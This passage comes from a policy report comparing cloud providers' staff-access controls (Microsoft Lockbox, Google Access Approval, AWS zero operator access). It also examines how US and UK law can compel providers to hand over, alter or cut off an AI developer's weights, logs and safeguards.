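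Google notifies the customer by email or by a message that the customer's software can process. If the customer does nothing, Google's staff get no access. A customer that approves the request sets when access ends and can revoke it earlier. According to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*, an approval covers any Google employee whose justification and location match the request. Access also ends when the reason for it no longer applies, for example when Google closes the support case.

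Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists more than a hundred services, many more than Microsoft's list for Azure. They include Google's encryption key service, permissions system, logging service and specialised AI chips, as well as Model Armor, which filters AI models' prompts and answers.

Google's exceptions also differ from Microsoft's. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* covers both features. Google does not log an access, or ask for approval, in these cases:

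- The law forbids Google to notify the customer.
- The customer has given the Google employee permission through its own access rules, in which case its ordinary audit logs can record the activity.
- The access does not target the customer's data, as when staff calculate the average size of records in a database that holds several customers' content.
- The information is only a public identifier or the name of a resource, such as a virtual machine.
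- The access comes from Google's standard automated systems and code.

Google may also approve a request on the customer's behalf during a time-sensitive outage. It logs the request as automatically approved, so the customer can at least find out. Google does not automatically approve requests for customers of two products with additional regional controls, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. Google's approach is better than Microsoft's emergency exception, under which the customer gets no request.

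Google's legal exception is also narrower than Microsoft's, at least on paper. Microsoft exempts every legal demand, while Google exempts only those that the law forbids it to mention. Read literally, Google's wording means that an order without a secrecy requirement should produce a log entry and even an approval request, although the customer's refusal probably wouldn't stop Google from complying with the order.

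The exception for automated systems matters because automated work can do great damage without anyone looking at customer data, as it did to UniSuper. Google checks that each automated job comes from code that several people have reviewed for security and privacy. Like Google's other internal reviews, this restrains a single engineer more than it restrains the company.

### Amazon's claim that there is nothing to approve

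Amazon's Nitro design avoids the problem of exceptions by giving Amazon's operators no general means of reading a customer's data. The company applies the same idea to Bedrock, its service for using AI models made by Amazon and others. All Bedrock models run on an engine with "zero operator access", according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes this as eliminating any technical means for AWS operators to access customer data.

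If the claim is true and Amazon's staff have no tool that can read customers' data, the data is better protected from being read than it would be with an approval feature. Approval features exist only because engineers have such tools. Amazon's staff would have to build one before they could use it in an emergency or under a court order. There is also no approver who might give in to repeated requests.

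The customer has to trust the design, though, and doesn't get regular requests that would show how it works in practice. The main outside evidence is the NCC Group review. AWS commissioned it in late 2022 to examine the system's architecture (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). According to AWS, one claim NCC Group assessed is that no employee can deploy code directly onto the host machines. This restriction limits individual employees but not Amazon as a company, which still controls the software.

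### A gate run by the party it restrains

Even if Microsoft removed all the exceptions, Lockbox would still have a weakness, because the customer controls only the answer to a request. Microsoft's software decides whether the request needs the customer's consent, keeps the engineer out until the customer answers, and writes the log.

Microsoft suggests that customers check whether it follows its own process by comparing the notification emails with the request history in the administration portal. This would reveal some errors, such as an approval that no one at the customer remembers giving. But Microsoft produces both the emails and the history, and access that bypassed Lockbox would appear in neither. Microsoft also refers customers to an outside auditor's report, which is better evidence, though it covers the controls the auditor tested and not any particular instance of access.

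An empty Lockbox log is therefore good evidence about routine support, but it provides no evidence about the exceptions. If Microsoft handed over a developer's data under a legal demand, the log would not show it.

The approval step also relies on Microsoft's identity system. Microsoft says only the customer's Global Administrators can appoint Lockbox approvers for Microsoft 365, and only the customer decides who is a Global Administrator. But an intruder using the 2025 actor-token flaw in that system could have acted as an approver.

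Customers cannot install their own approval gate inside Microsoft's systems, so they have to rely on Microsoft's. Microsoft has strong commercial reasons not to bypass Lockbox secretly, but those reasons don't protect customers when an engineer acts on a legal demand or in a declared emergency, because the published process allows both exceptions.

### What the feature achieves

Lockbox makes casual access less likely. An engineer who needs a customer's data has to give a reason and may wait days for an answer, so using standard tools is usually easier. The customer can also compare each request with its own support tickets and question any it doesn't recognise, although some requests concern problems that Microsoft found itself.

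The records are useful to auditors, so Miller advises customers to enable the Azure version even if they already manage their keys well. Microsoft says the Microsoft 365 version helps customers meet obligations under FedRAMP and HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

Withholding approval can harm the customer's own service, however. Microsoft warns Power Platform customers that waiting for their approval could prolong an outage. Google Cloud, in an older description of Access Approval, says that its service guarantees do not cover disruption to the extent that the customer's use of the feature contributed to it. It also advises against using the feature for projects that may need high availability and rapid support. An AI developer that sells access to a model runs that kind of project, so its approver will find it very hard to refuse a request while the service is down and customers are complaining.

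The approver may not understand the request. The ticket shows why the engineer wants access but not necessarily which commands the engineer will run, so the approver is in a similar position to the Pentagon's digital escorts. Microsoft reduces this risk in Microsoft 365 by limiting engineers to commands approved in advance.

### Ways to strengthen it

One improvement is to have someone outside the provider oversee its engineers' access. Microsoft has moved part of the way towards this in Europe with a programme called Data Guardian. Microsoft's *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations* says that the company's own staff living in Europe would approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems holding European customers' data. Microsoft's *One year on* (2026) refers more loosely to "personnel residing in Europe". Stanciuc's *Microsoft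 adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Microsoft was giving a European partner a role overseeing engineers' remote logins.

Another company's staff have less reason than a Microsoft manager to approve a request without scrutiny. How much this helps depends on whether the partner can block a login or only observe it, and on whether its staff understand what the engineers are doing. Remote logins are only one route into a customer's systems.

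Microsoft is also adding an access log called Production Touch Ledger, which nobody can alter without leaving evidence. The log would still miss any access that Microsoft's systems never recorded, so the partner would ideally keep its own record of every login and compare the two.

A stronger change would tie approval to encryption, so that the system releases the key to the data only if the customer approves. Google offers something close to this. A customer can have approvals signed with its own key, which it may keep outside Google's cloud. Google Cloud says that administrative access requests then go ahead only if the approvals carry a signature from that key. The customer can also combine this with a feature that shows Google's reason for each use of an encryption key. Microsoft now lets customers keep the root keys for one of its key services on hardware they own or with a third party,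 according to *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026). With such a design, the customer's refusal can have a technical effect that does not depend wholly on the provider's workflow, at least while the data stays encrypted.

Some easier changes would also help, and none would require new technology. Microsoft could notify customers after every emergency access unless the law forbids it, and could let Power Platform customers revoke an approval, as Google does.

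### The five safeguards behind Lockbox

Suppose the developer with five safeguards in one account uses Azure and turns on Lockbox. An engineer investigating slow performance asks for access to the storage that holds the encrypted weights and to the virtual machine that runs the model. Lockbox covers both services, so the developer can refuse. It can also refuse a request to read the usage log if it keeps the log in Log Analytics. Lockbox adds useful protection for the weights and the log against an over-curious or careless engineer.

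If a government serves Microsoft with a lawful demand for the usage log, the developer gets no Lockbox request. The developer's two-person rule does not help, because it applies to the developer's own employees copying the weights. Its alarm may not go off either, because it is triggered by events in the log, and Microsoft's copying of the log might not create one.

Lockbox helps even less against attempts to alter the safeguards. Microsoft describes it as a control on access to customer data, but the two-person rule is a permission setting, and the misuse filter depends on settings that the control plane applies. An engineer who logs in to the filter's virtual machine should need approval, but a change that Microsoft makes through its own automated systems may not require anyone to look at the developer's data, and so may not generate a request. Google's coverage is wider because its list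 includes its permissions system and Model Armor, but its exception for automated systems leaves a similar gap.

Lockbox is effectively a sixth safeguard in the same account, and an event that defeats the other five could defeat it too. It also does not let the developer refuse a withdrawal of service, because Microsoft would have no reason to send a Lockbox request before closing the account or stopping the machines.

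## What can a government make a provider hand over?

A US court can order an American cloud provider to hand over almost any customer data it holds or controls, anywhere in the world. Lawyers call this compelled disclosure. The order goes to the provider, not the customer, and a judge can forbid the provider to mention it. The customer would not learn of it through Customer Lockbox either. Other governments have similar powers over companies in their jurisdiction, but US law matters most here because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American.

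### The Microsoft Ireland case

US investigators obtain data from email and cloud companies under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which originally did not mention data kept abroad. In December 2013 a judge in New York approved a warrant for a Microsoft email account in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which it stored on a server in Dublin. It argued that an American warrant had no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland.

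A federal appeals court sided with Microsoft in July 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), a white paper defending the law that followed, calls this the first such ruling since 1986 and notes that many other US courts disagreed with it. After the ruling, some providers refused to produce data stored abroad, even when investigators were pursuing Americans over crimes in the United States. The department also could no longer obtain such data for foreign police forces that asked for its help.

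A rule based on location works badly for cloud storage. Large providers split data into pieces and move it between countries automatically, and sometimes they don't know where a particular piece is. Under the appeals court's rule, whether a warrant worked could depend on where a provider's software had put a file at the time.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, before the Court ruled, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

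### Possession, custody or control

Congress settled the matter in 18 U.S.C. § 2713, which requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose communications and customer records "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States.

A provider possesses the data on its own machines. Control is broader. The U.S. Department of Justice explains it using the official commentary on the Budapest Convention, an international cybercrime treaty, which says a company controls data it does not physically hold if it can freely have the data produced. In civil lawsuits, American courts disagree about what control means. Some ask whether a company has a legal right to obtain the data, and others ask whether it could obtain the data in practice. The practical test is worse for a customer whose provider is technically able to read the customer's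 files but has promised not to.

Even if a contract states that the developer owns its model weights, a court deciding whether the provider must hand them over considers only whether the provider possesses or controls them. Signing the contract with a provider's European subsidiary may not help either, because a court can look at whether the American parent controls the subsidiary's data. Even a wholly European provider may come under US jurisdiction if it directs enough of its business at American customers, and how much is enough depends on the facts of each case.

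The CLOUD Act did not change the level of proof investigators need, which depends on what they want to obtain. The table lists the main legal tools, including two for national security.

| Tool | Who approves it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor or grand jury | Basic account details, such as names, payment methods and connection times |
| Court order for records | A judge, if specific facts show that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation | Other records about a customer, but not content |
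| Search warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Content, such as emails and stored files, and all of the above |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Subscriber and billing records |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under rules a court approves yearly | Communications of foreigners abroad |

Probable cause is the most demanding of these standards. An investigator must swear to facts that give good reason to believe that a specific crime has happened or is happening and that the place to be searched contains evidence of it. The warrant must also describe the data it covers. The Justice Department considers this one of the strictest standards in the world and says it rules out fishing expeditions and bulk collection.

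### Objecting on grounds of foreign law

The CLOUD Act gives a provider 14 days to ask the court to change or cancel an American order that would force it to break another country's law. The provider can do this only if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither a "US person" (a category that includes American companies) nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure risks breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. According to EconoTimes' *Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026), the court then weighs the two governments' interests, the provider's ties to the United States, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it in a less damaging way.

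An American AI developer gets no benefit from this procedure because it is a US person. Its provider can still object that an order is invalid or far too broad.

The agreements have a separate purpose, which is to let police in one country send a demand directly to a provider in the other. Each country removes the legal obstacles that would stop its companies from answering the other's orders. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Orders under them must concern serious crime and identify a particular person or account, and foreign governments may not use them to target Americans. The United States doesn't need an agreement to serve an order on Microsoft or Amazon. Without one, though, the provider can't use the special objection, which mainly hurts the foreign customer. The U.S. Department of Justice says that courts would then apply an older balancing test that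 also considers the other country's interests.

The European Union has been negotiating an agreement since 2019. Canada is also in talks, according to a letter from Senator Ron Wyden's office. His office urged the US government to use the talks to prevent Canada from secretly ordering American companies to help spy on Americans. Canadians and Europeans raise much the same concern about American law.

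### Orders that forbid telling the customer

A provider may normally tell a customer that it has received a warrant for the customer's data. A judge can forbid this if the judge finds reason to believe that telling the customer would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. Justice Department policy generally limits these gag orders to one year.

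Gag orders are common. Tom Burt, then a Microsoft vice president, told a committee of the House of Representatives in June 2021 that Microsoft received between 2,400 and 3,500 a year from federal law enforcement, covering a quarter to a third of the legal demands it received from them. Most of the legal demands Microsoft receives concern ordinary consumers, so few of these orders would have affected a company the size of an AI developer. But a gag order removes the customer's most useful protection, the chance to hire a lawyer and object before the provider hands over the data. The provider can object on the customer's behalf, but it knows less about the data and has less reason to fight.

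### From the judge to the data

A hypothetical case shows how these rules combine. Federal agents are investigating a gang that breaks into hospital computers, and they believe it wrote its tools with an American developer's model. The developer keeps its usage log on Azure, in a Dublin data centre. The agents also suspect one of the developer's engineers of helping the gang.

The agents first send Microsoft a letter requiring it to keep a copy of the log for 90 days, which they can do without a judge. One agent then sets out the evidence in a sworn statement, and a judge approves a warrant naming the crime, the account and the dates. The prosecutor also asks for a gag order because the engineer might delete evidence if warned, and the judge grants one for a year.

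Microsoft's lawyers check the warrant and try to redirect the agents to the developer. They might suggest serving the developer's head of legal affairs, who could keep the matter from the engineer. If the agents refuse, Microsoft can challenge the gag order or the breadth of the warrant, but it can't object that the log is in Ireland, because § 2713 applies wherever the data is stored.

Microsoft then copies the log. If the developer has left encryption on its default settings, Microsoft holds the keys and can produce a readable copy. It may be unable to pick out the gang's prompts, because it doesn't know how the developer organised the log. It might therefore hand over everything from the relevant dates, including prompts from many people with no connection to the case, and leave the agents to search the copy for what the warrant describes.

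The developer may not learn of the warrant until the gag order expires a year later, or later if the prosecutor obtains an extension.

### Why investigators would go to the provider

The developer in this example could have found the gang's prompts far more precisely than Microsoft. Justice Department guidance recognises this and tells prosecutors to "seek data directly from the enterprise, if practical" and if doing so would not compromise the investigation. An American court can easily order an American developer to produce data, so prosecutors usually have little reason to involve its provider.

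Investigators have already sent legal demands directly to AI companies. Forbes reported in October 2025 on a federal warrant that required OpenAI to provide information about a ChatGPT user whose prompts had come up in a child-abuse investigation. The agents did not need to go through Microsoft, which hosts much of OpenAI's computing.

The main exception is an investigation of the developer itself, or of someone senior enough there to learn about a warrant. Investigators might also prefer the provider if they expected the developer to fight the demand in court for months, or if the developer had deleted a file that survived in the provider's backups. If the developer is foreign, the provider may be the only company involved that a US court can easily compel.

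The CLOUD Act therefore affects American and foreign developers differently. If a French developer rents machines from Amazon, the US government can demand the developer's data from Amazon, even if it might otherwise have had no way to get it. The government could always demand data from an American developer directly, but renting from a cloud provider adds the risk that the government will obtain the data without the developer's knowledge.

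### Section 702 and national security letters

Criminal warrants offer the most protection because a judge examines each one. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approved the government's general rules for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*. The government could then direct providers to help it target non-Americans whom it reasonably believed to be abroad. No judge approved individual targets. US intelligence agencies had an estimated 349,823 such targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

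Congress widened Section 702's definition of a provider in April 2024. The definition already covered cloud companies, and Congress added any other service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, except for a few types of business such as hotels and restaurants. The New York Times reported that the change followed a court dispute with a data-centre operator. An AI developer that moved from a hyperscaler's cloud into a rented building would not necessarily escape the law, because a landlord with access to its servers could receive a directive even if the landlord offered no communications service.

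Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026), but the surveillance continues. The Brennan Center, an advocacy group, explains that the court's approval of 17 March 2026, and the directives issued under it, stay valid until March 2027 even without the statute. Yahoo tested this in 2008 by refusing to obey a directive after an earlier version of the law had lapsed, and the court ruled against it. Providers could bring new challenges, but advocates on all sides expect them to fail (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). In early December 2026 Congress was still considering whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill. The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. That requirement would not help a foreign user.

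The government can't target an American AI developer under Section 702, because the company counts as a US person, but it can target the developer's users abroad. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication under the law. If such conversations do count, an agency could seek a foreign official's prompts from the developer or from the provider that hosts it.

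The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval, but can use it to obtain only subscriber and billing information, not the content of prompts or files. It can attach a gag order, which the recipient can challenge in court.

### Weights, prompts, logs and settings

Congress did not write the Stored Communications Act with AI models in mind, so applying it to a developer's data is partly guesswork. Stored prompts and answers are the easiest to classify. They are content, so investigators need a warrant for them. A usage log usually mixes content with records, such as the time of each request and the account that made it, and investigators can get the records with less evidence.

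Model weights are harder to classify. The Act defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data. It covers material that a customer sends to a computing service and material that the service creates by processing it. Weights that a developer uploads fit the first description, and weights that it trains on rented machines arguably fit the second. The developer could argue that its model is a product rather than a communication, but winning that argument might leave it worse off, because weights outside the Act would lose the Act's protections and a prosecutor could try to get them with an ordinary subpoena.

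In criminal cases, the warrant standard protects weights more than any definition does. Investigators have to show that the file is probably evidence of a crime. They could do so if a thief had copied a model into a cloud account, or if they suspected someone of exporting one illegally. They would find it very difficult if they only wanted to learn how a leading developer's model worked. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the government does not use the Act to take foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American companies. That assurance does not mention military or intelligence interest in a foreign model.

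Safeguard settings may be easier to obtain than the weights they protect. The code of a misuse filter, kept in the developer's storage, is probably content. But the provider's own control plane stores and applies the account's permission rules, so a prosecutor could argue that they are records about a customer, which a judge can order the provider to disclose without probable cause. Those rules would reveal who can approve copying the weights and which events set off an alarm. An order to change a safeguard, rather than disclose it, raises a separate legal question.

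A provider can't hand over what it doesn't have. When Signal, an encrypted messaging service, answered a grand jury subpoena in October 2026, it supplied only the dates an account was created and last connected, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. An AI developer could likewise delete its prompts after a few days, though not its models' weights, which it needs to run them. Deleting the prompts would leave it with less evidence when it investigated misuse of its models.

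### Data the provider has no key to

The CLOUD Act does not require a provider to decrypt anything. The U.S. Department of Justice calls it "encryption neutral", meaning that it neither creates a power to order decryption nor prevents providers from helping to decrypt data. A provider without the key can comply by handing over the encrypted data.

Whether a provider can hand over readable data depends on who can use the encryption key. A provider that holds the key can decrypt the data. If the developer keeps the key outside the provider's systems and refuses to release it, the provider can hand over only encrypted files.

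A customer-managed key in the provider's own key service falls between the two, and its legal position is untested. A prosecutor would argue that the provider controls the readable data because its systems store the key and decrypt the data. The provider would answer that it can't use the key without the customer's permission. That answer is much stronger if the provider's hardware prevents such use than if only company policy does.

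A similar problem arises with the readable weights of a running model if the provider has no way to read its customers' memory, as AWS says of its Nitro machines. The Stored Communications Act requires a provider to disclose stored data, but nothing in § 2713 clearly requires it to build a tool for capturing data it can't currently reach. Section 702 is broader because it requires providers to give the government any assistance needed to carry out the surveillance. The public doesn't know how broadly the court has interpreted that duty.

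### How often it happens

Demands for business customers' data appear to be rare. In the early 2020s, Microsoft reported roughly 100 to 200 law-enforcement demands worldwide about enterprise cloud customers every six months, compared with more than 20,000 about consumers. It rejected or redirected many of the enterprise demands, and authorities withdrew others. Amazon said in 2025 that, since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States.

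This is fairly good evidence that American police do not routinely use the CLOUD Act to read foreign companies' files, but much weaker evidence about the risk to an AI developer. The reports count demands, not the amount of data, so a warrant for a log containing millions of people's prompts would count as one demand. US law also allows companies to report national security demands only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 499.

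### The French Senate hearing

On 10 June 2025, a senator on a French Senate inquiry into public procurement asked Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without the French authorities' agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, said he could not, but that it had never happened. He added that Microsoft examines each demand, resists those without a proper legal basis and must comply with the rest.

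Opponents of American cloud services widely quoted the first half of that answer. It accurately described the law and disclosed no secret transfer of data, and an Amazon or Google executive would have had to say much the same. It mattered because it contradicted a common assumption among buyers that data kept in a European data centre is subject only to European law.

### The dispute over the Act

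The US government has been trying to stop foreign officials from acting on this concern. On 23 November 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats a cable telling them to defend the CLOUD Act to foreign governments by 19 December. Reuters obtained the cable, which the State Department has not published. *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (The News International, 2026) reports that Rubio gave the diplomats three arguments: the American system has legal safeguards, including judicial review; many other countries have similar laws; and nobody should equate the Act with China's rules, which give companies no due process or right of appeal.

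Rubio's stated worry was American companies' sales, which he said were threatened by France's SecNumCloud certification, a proposed EU law and a debate in Malaysia. CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reports that an earlier cable told diplomats to track proposals to restrict cross-border data flows.

The second argument is the strongest. The Budapest Convention, which had more than 60 members in 2019, requires each member to be able to compel companies on its territory to produce data they control. The U.S. Department of Justice lists France, Belgium, Ireland and Canada among the countries that claim this power over data stored abroad, so a French critic who objects to the principle is also objecting to French law.

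But the same rule gives some countries much more power than others. The largest cloud providers are American, so a US judge can reach far more French data through them than a French judge can reach American data through French providers. The Justice Department's own figures point to this imbalance, since the United States receives many more requests for electronic evidence than it sends. The department cites this as a reason foreign police will gain most from the agreements, but Europeans can fairly see it as a measure of their dependence on American providers.

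The US government and its critics also disagree about whether the Act changed the law. The Justice Department says that it only restored the long-standing understanding of US law. This fairly describes how most courts had ruled, but the appeals court for New York had held the opposite for nearly two years, so the Act extended the reach of warrants there.

The European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor concluded in 2019 that an American order alone does not normally entitle a company to send personal data out of the EU, and that such an order should rest on an international agreement. A US court can therefore order a provider to disclose data, and a European regulator may fine the provider for complying. For an AI developer, this affects prompts and logs more than weights, because European privacy law protects information about people, not trade secrets.

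The Canadian government acknowledges in a white paper on public cloud services that Canada cannot have full sovereignty over data held by a provider subject to foreign law. In 2025, researchers at the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, warned that the planned agreement with the United States would let American police send demands directly to companies in Canada without review by a Canadian court.

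Rubio's first and third arguments are right about criminal warrants. An independent judge has to approve each one, and a provider can challenge it in public or on appeal, which distinguishes the American system sharply from China's. The arguments are less convincing about Section 702, under which no judge approves individual targets and the people affected almost never find out. Many foreign officials who say they fear the CLOUD Act are probably worried about this kind of surveillance, so a defence of the Act alone will not reassure them. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, adds that allies see the United States as a country that lacks comprehensive privacy protections and whose diplomacy partly serves its companies' commercial interests.

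## Can a provider be ordered, or choose, to change or cut off a service?

A warrant can make a provider hand over a developer's data, but it does not by itself make the provider change a safeguard or stop a service. Other American and British laws let officials order a company to alter its own systems in some circumstances, though courts have not settled how far those laws go. Cutting off a service is legally simpler, because sanctions can require it and standard contracts let a provider choose to do it.

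### The All Writs Act and the locked iPhone

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets American federal courts issue orders that are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law" (quoted in Lowell Milken Institute, *All Writs Act Handout*, 2016). Each order must support something the court can already do, such as carrying out a search warrant.

In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an order under the All Writs Act that made the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. A later government filing, reposted in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*, lists the three factors the Court considered: the company was not too far removed from the case, the order did not burden it unduly, and the FBI could not have carried out the warrant without its help.

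The FBI tried to extend this precedent in 2016. It had a warrant to search the iPhone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, but the phone was locked and could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California told Apple to disable the erase function, let the FBI enter passcodes electronically, and remove any delay the phone's software added between guesses. The court suggested that Apple do this by writing software that would run only on that phone. Apple would have to sign it, because an iPhone accepts system software only with Apple's digital signature.

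The judge ordered Apple to remove the features that made a short passcode hard to guess, not to decrypt anything. An order to weaken an AI developer's safeguards would look similar. The Apple order also depended on the company's position as the root of authority for every iPhone, which resembles a cloud provider's position over its own machines.

Apple objected that the code would create a back door to other iPhones, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supported Apple in court. The government told the court on 28 March that it had got into the phone without Apple, and the judge cancelled her order the next day, according to Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. No higher court ruled on the dispute.

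In an earlier drugs case in Brooklyn, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc.*, Orenstein (2016) reached the opposite conclusion, holding that the Act did not allow the court to make Apple bypass a phone's passcode. ZwillGen's *NY Magistrate Rejects DOJ Request to Compel Apple to Extract iPhone Data* (2016), by the law firm that represented Apple, says the judge considered only whether the All Writs Act already gave the government this power, not whether the government should have it. An important part of the reasoning was that Congress had considered imposing such duties on technology companies and had not done so. But a magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts.

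In 2003 a federal appeals court rejected an order that made a company use its in-car emergency system to listen to a suspect's conversations. The eavesdropping stopped the emergency service from working, and the wiretap law requires that a company's help interfere with its service as little as possible. An AI developer could use this reasoning against an order that would take its model offline. The argument would be weaker against an order to quietly remove a safeguard while leaving the model running.

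### A cloud provider in Apple's place

A cloud provider would have a weaker case than Apple on two of the Supreme Court's three factors. Apple could say that it had sold the phone and no longer had anything to do with it, whereas a provider owns the machine and runs it every day. CIO's *Apple ordered to assist in unlocking iPhone used by San Bernardino attacker* notes that the Act does not allow "unreasonably burdensome" demands. Apple told the court that writing the software would take six to ten staff two to four weeks. A provider might need only a few minutes to change a permission rule, which would be hard to describe as unreasonably burdensome.

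The third factor favours the developer, which can usually make the change itself, unless the government suspects the developer's own management.

The Act's most important limit is that an order must support existing legal process, such as a warrant. A prosecutor with a warrant for a usage log might persuade a judge to order the provider to override a setting that blocks the search. An official who only wanted a model to answer questions that its misuse filter blocks would have no such warrant.

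### Britain's technical capability notices

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the government can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help carry out surveillance warrants. The notice does not itself authorise any surveillance. The government's *Notices regime code of practice* (2025) says that the law covers cloud services and that a notice may require an operator to keep the ability to remove encryption.

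Before issuing a notice, ministers must consult the company and consider the notice's benefits, cost and technical feasibility, and how many users it would affect. A senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, then reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate. Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds to it. A company that objects can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases.

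A notice can require an operator to remove only encryption that the operator applied or that someone else applied on its behalf. If an AI developer encrypts its weights before uploading them and keeps the key, a notice to its cloud provider cannot require the provider to remove that encryption, though it could require the provider to remove its own default encryption. The developer might also receive its own notice, because the law covers services that help people create or store communications, and a chatbot arguably does.

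The government can enforce some notices in court against companies outside Britain, but not those that concern only "equipment interference", the legal term for hacking. Equipment interference warrants are the kind most likely to involve changing a system. The exception may not protect Amazon, Microsoft and Google much in practice, because all three have British businesses.

A company needs the government's permission to reveal that it has received a notice. Under the code, a notice can also include security measures that reduce the risk of unauthorised people learning about a warrant. A provider could therefore have a legal duty to stop a developer's alarm from revealing what the provider had done.

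### The order to Apple

In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British government had given Apple such a notice. It concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for Apple's iCloud storage that keeps the encryption keys on users' own devices, so Apple cannot read most of what they store. Apple withdrew the setting from new British users that month. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) says this appears to be how Apple complied. Users elsewhere kept the setting, although the order covered iCloud customers worldwide, according to a court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

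American officials objected, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand where it affected Americans. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order in September. According to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026), the new order covers only British users. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, infer that the government either replaced the first order or changed it substantially because of American pressure.

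The tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal challenge without ruling on whether the notice was lawful. Its judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), explain that it did so because circumstances had changed, and that Apple brought a second claim in July 2026. On 19 November the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice, rejecting the government's argument that confirmation would damage national security. One reason, according to Crane (2026) in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, was that the tribunal inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press.

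The content of the UK's technical capability notice to Apple remains secret. Apple questions whether the government may use the law to control the security features a company offers and whether the notice interferes too much with human rights, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice and the Investigatory Powers* (2026). The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep giving the police and intelligence agencies help that it has lawfully given them for years. The parties hope for a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

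So far the tribunal has limited only the secrecy around the notice, not the power itself. Apple's human-rights argument has a strong precedent. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that ordering Telegram, a messaging service, to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because complying would weaken encryption for all users. British courts must take that court's rulings into account but need not follow them.

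The Apple case suggests that a provider under pressure may remove a protection rather than secretly weaken it. Removal is less harmful to customers, because they can see that the protection is gone but would not know that it had been weakened.

### Which safeguards such orders could reach

No court has applied either law to an AI developer's safeguards. The table gives a plausible reading for a developer that keeps all five safeguards described earlier in one provider's cloud.

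| Safeguard | All Writs Act order to the provider | Technical capability notice to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | Possible if a warrant covers the weights and the provider can use the key | Possible only for encryption applied by the provider or on its behalf |
| Misuse filter | Unlikely, since turning it off would rarely help with a search | Unlikely, since a notice has to support surveillance powers |
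| Usage log | Possible if a setting stops the provider from carrying out a warrant | The likeliest target, because the log contains users' messages |
| Two-person rule | Possible if the rule blocks a search | Possible, by keeping a way for the provider to bypass the rule |
| Alarm | Possible if it would warn a suspect | Possible, as a measure to keep a warrant secret |

The misuse filter, which protects the public most directly, is the hardest safeguard for a government to change through these laws. Britain has a broader power, the national security notice, which can require an operator in the United Kingdom to take steps that ministers consider necessary for national security. The notice is also secret, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve it. A government that wanted to change a filter would probably use a power of this kind or threaten the developer's access to computing.

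### Sanctions and the prosecutor's email

Sanctions bar companies from doing business with people and organisations that a government has listed. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the US president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and ban Americans from providing services to those listed. No judge has to approve the decision beforehand. A person who deliberately breaks the ban can go to prison for up to 20 years, and the Treasury can fine a company even for breaking it by mistake, so companies tend to be cautious.

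President Trump used this law in February 2025 against the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. His order listed the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

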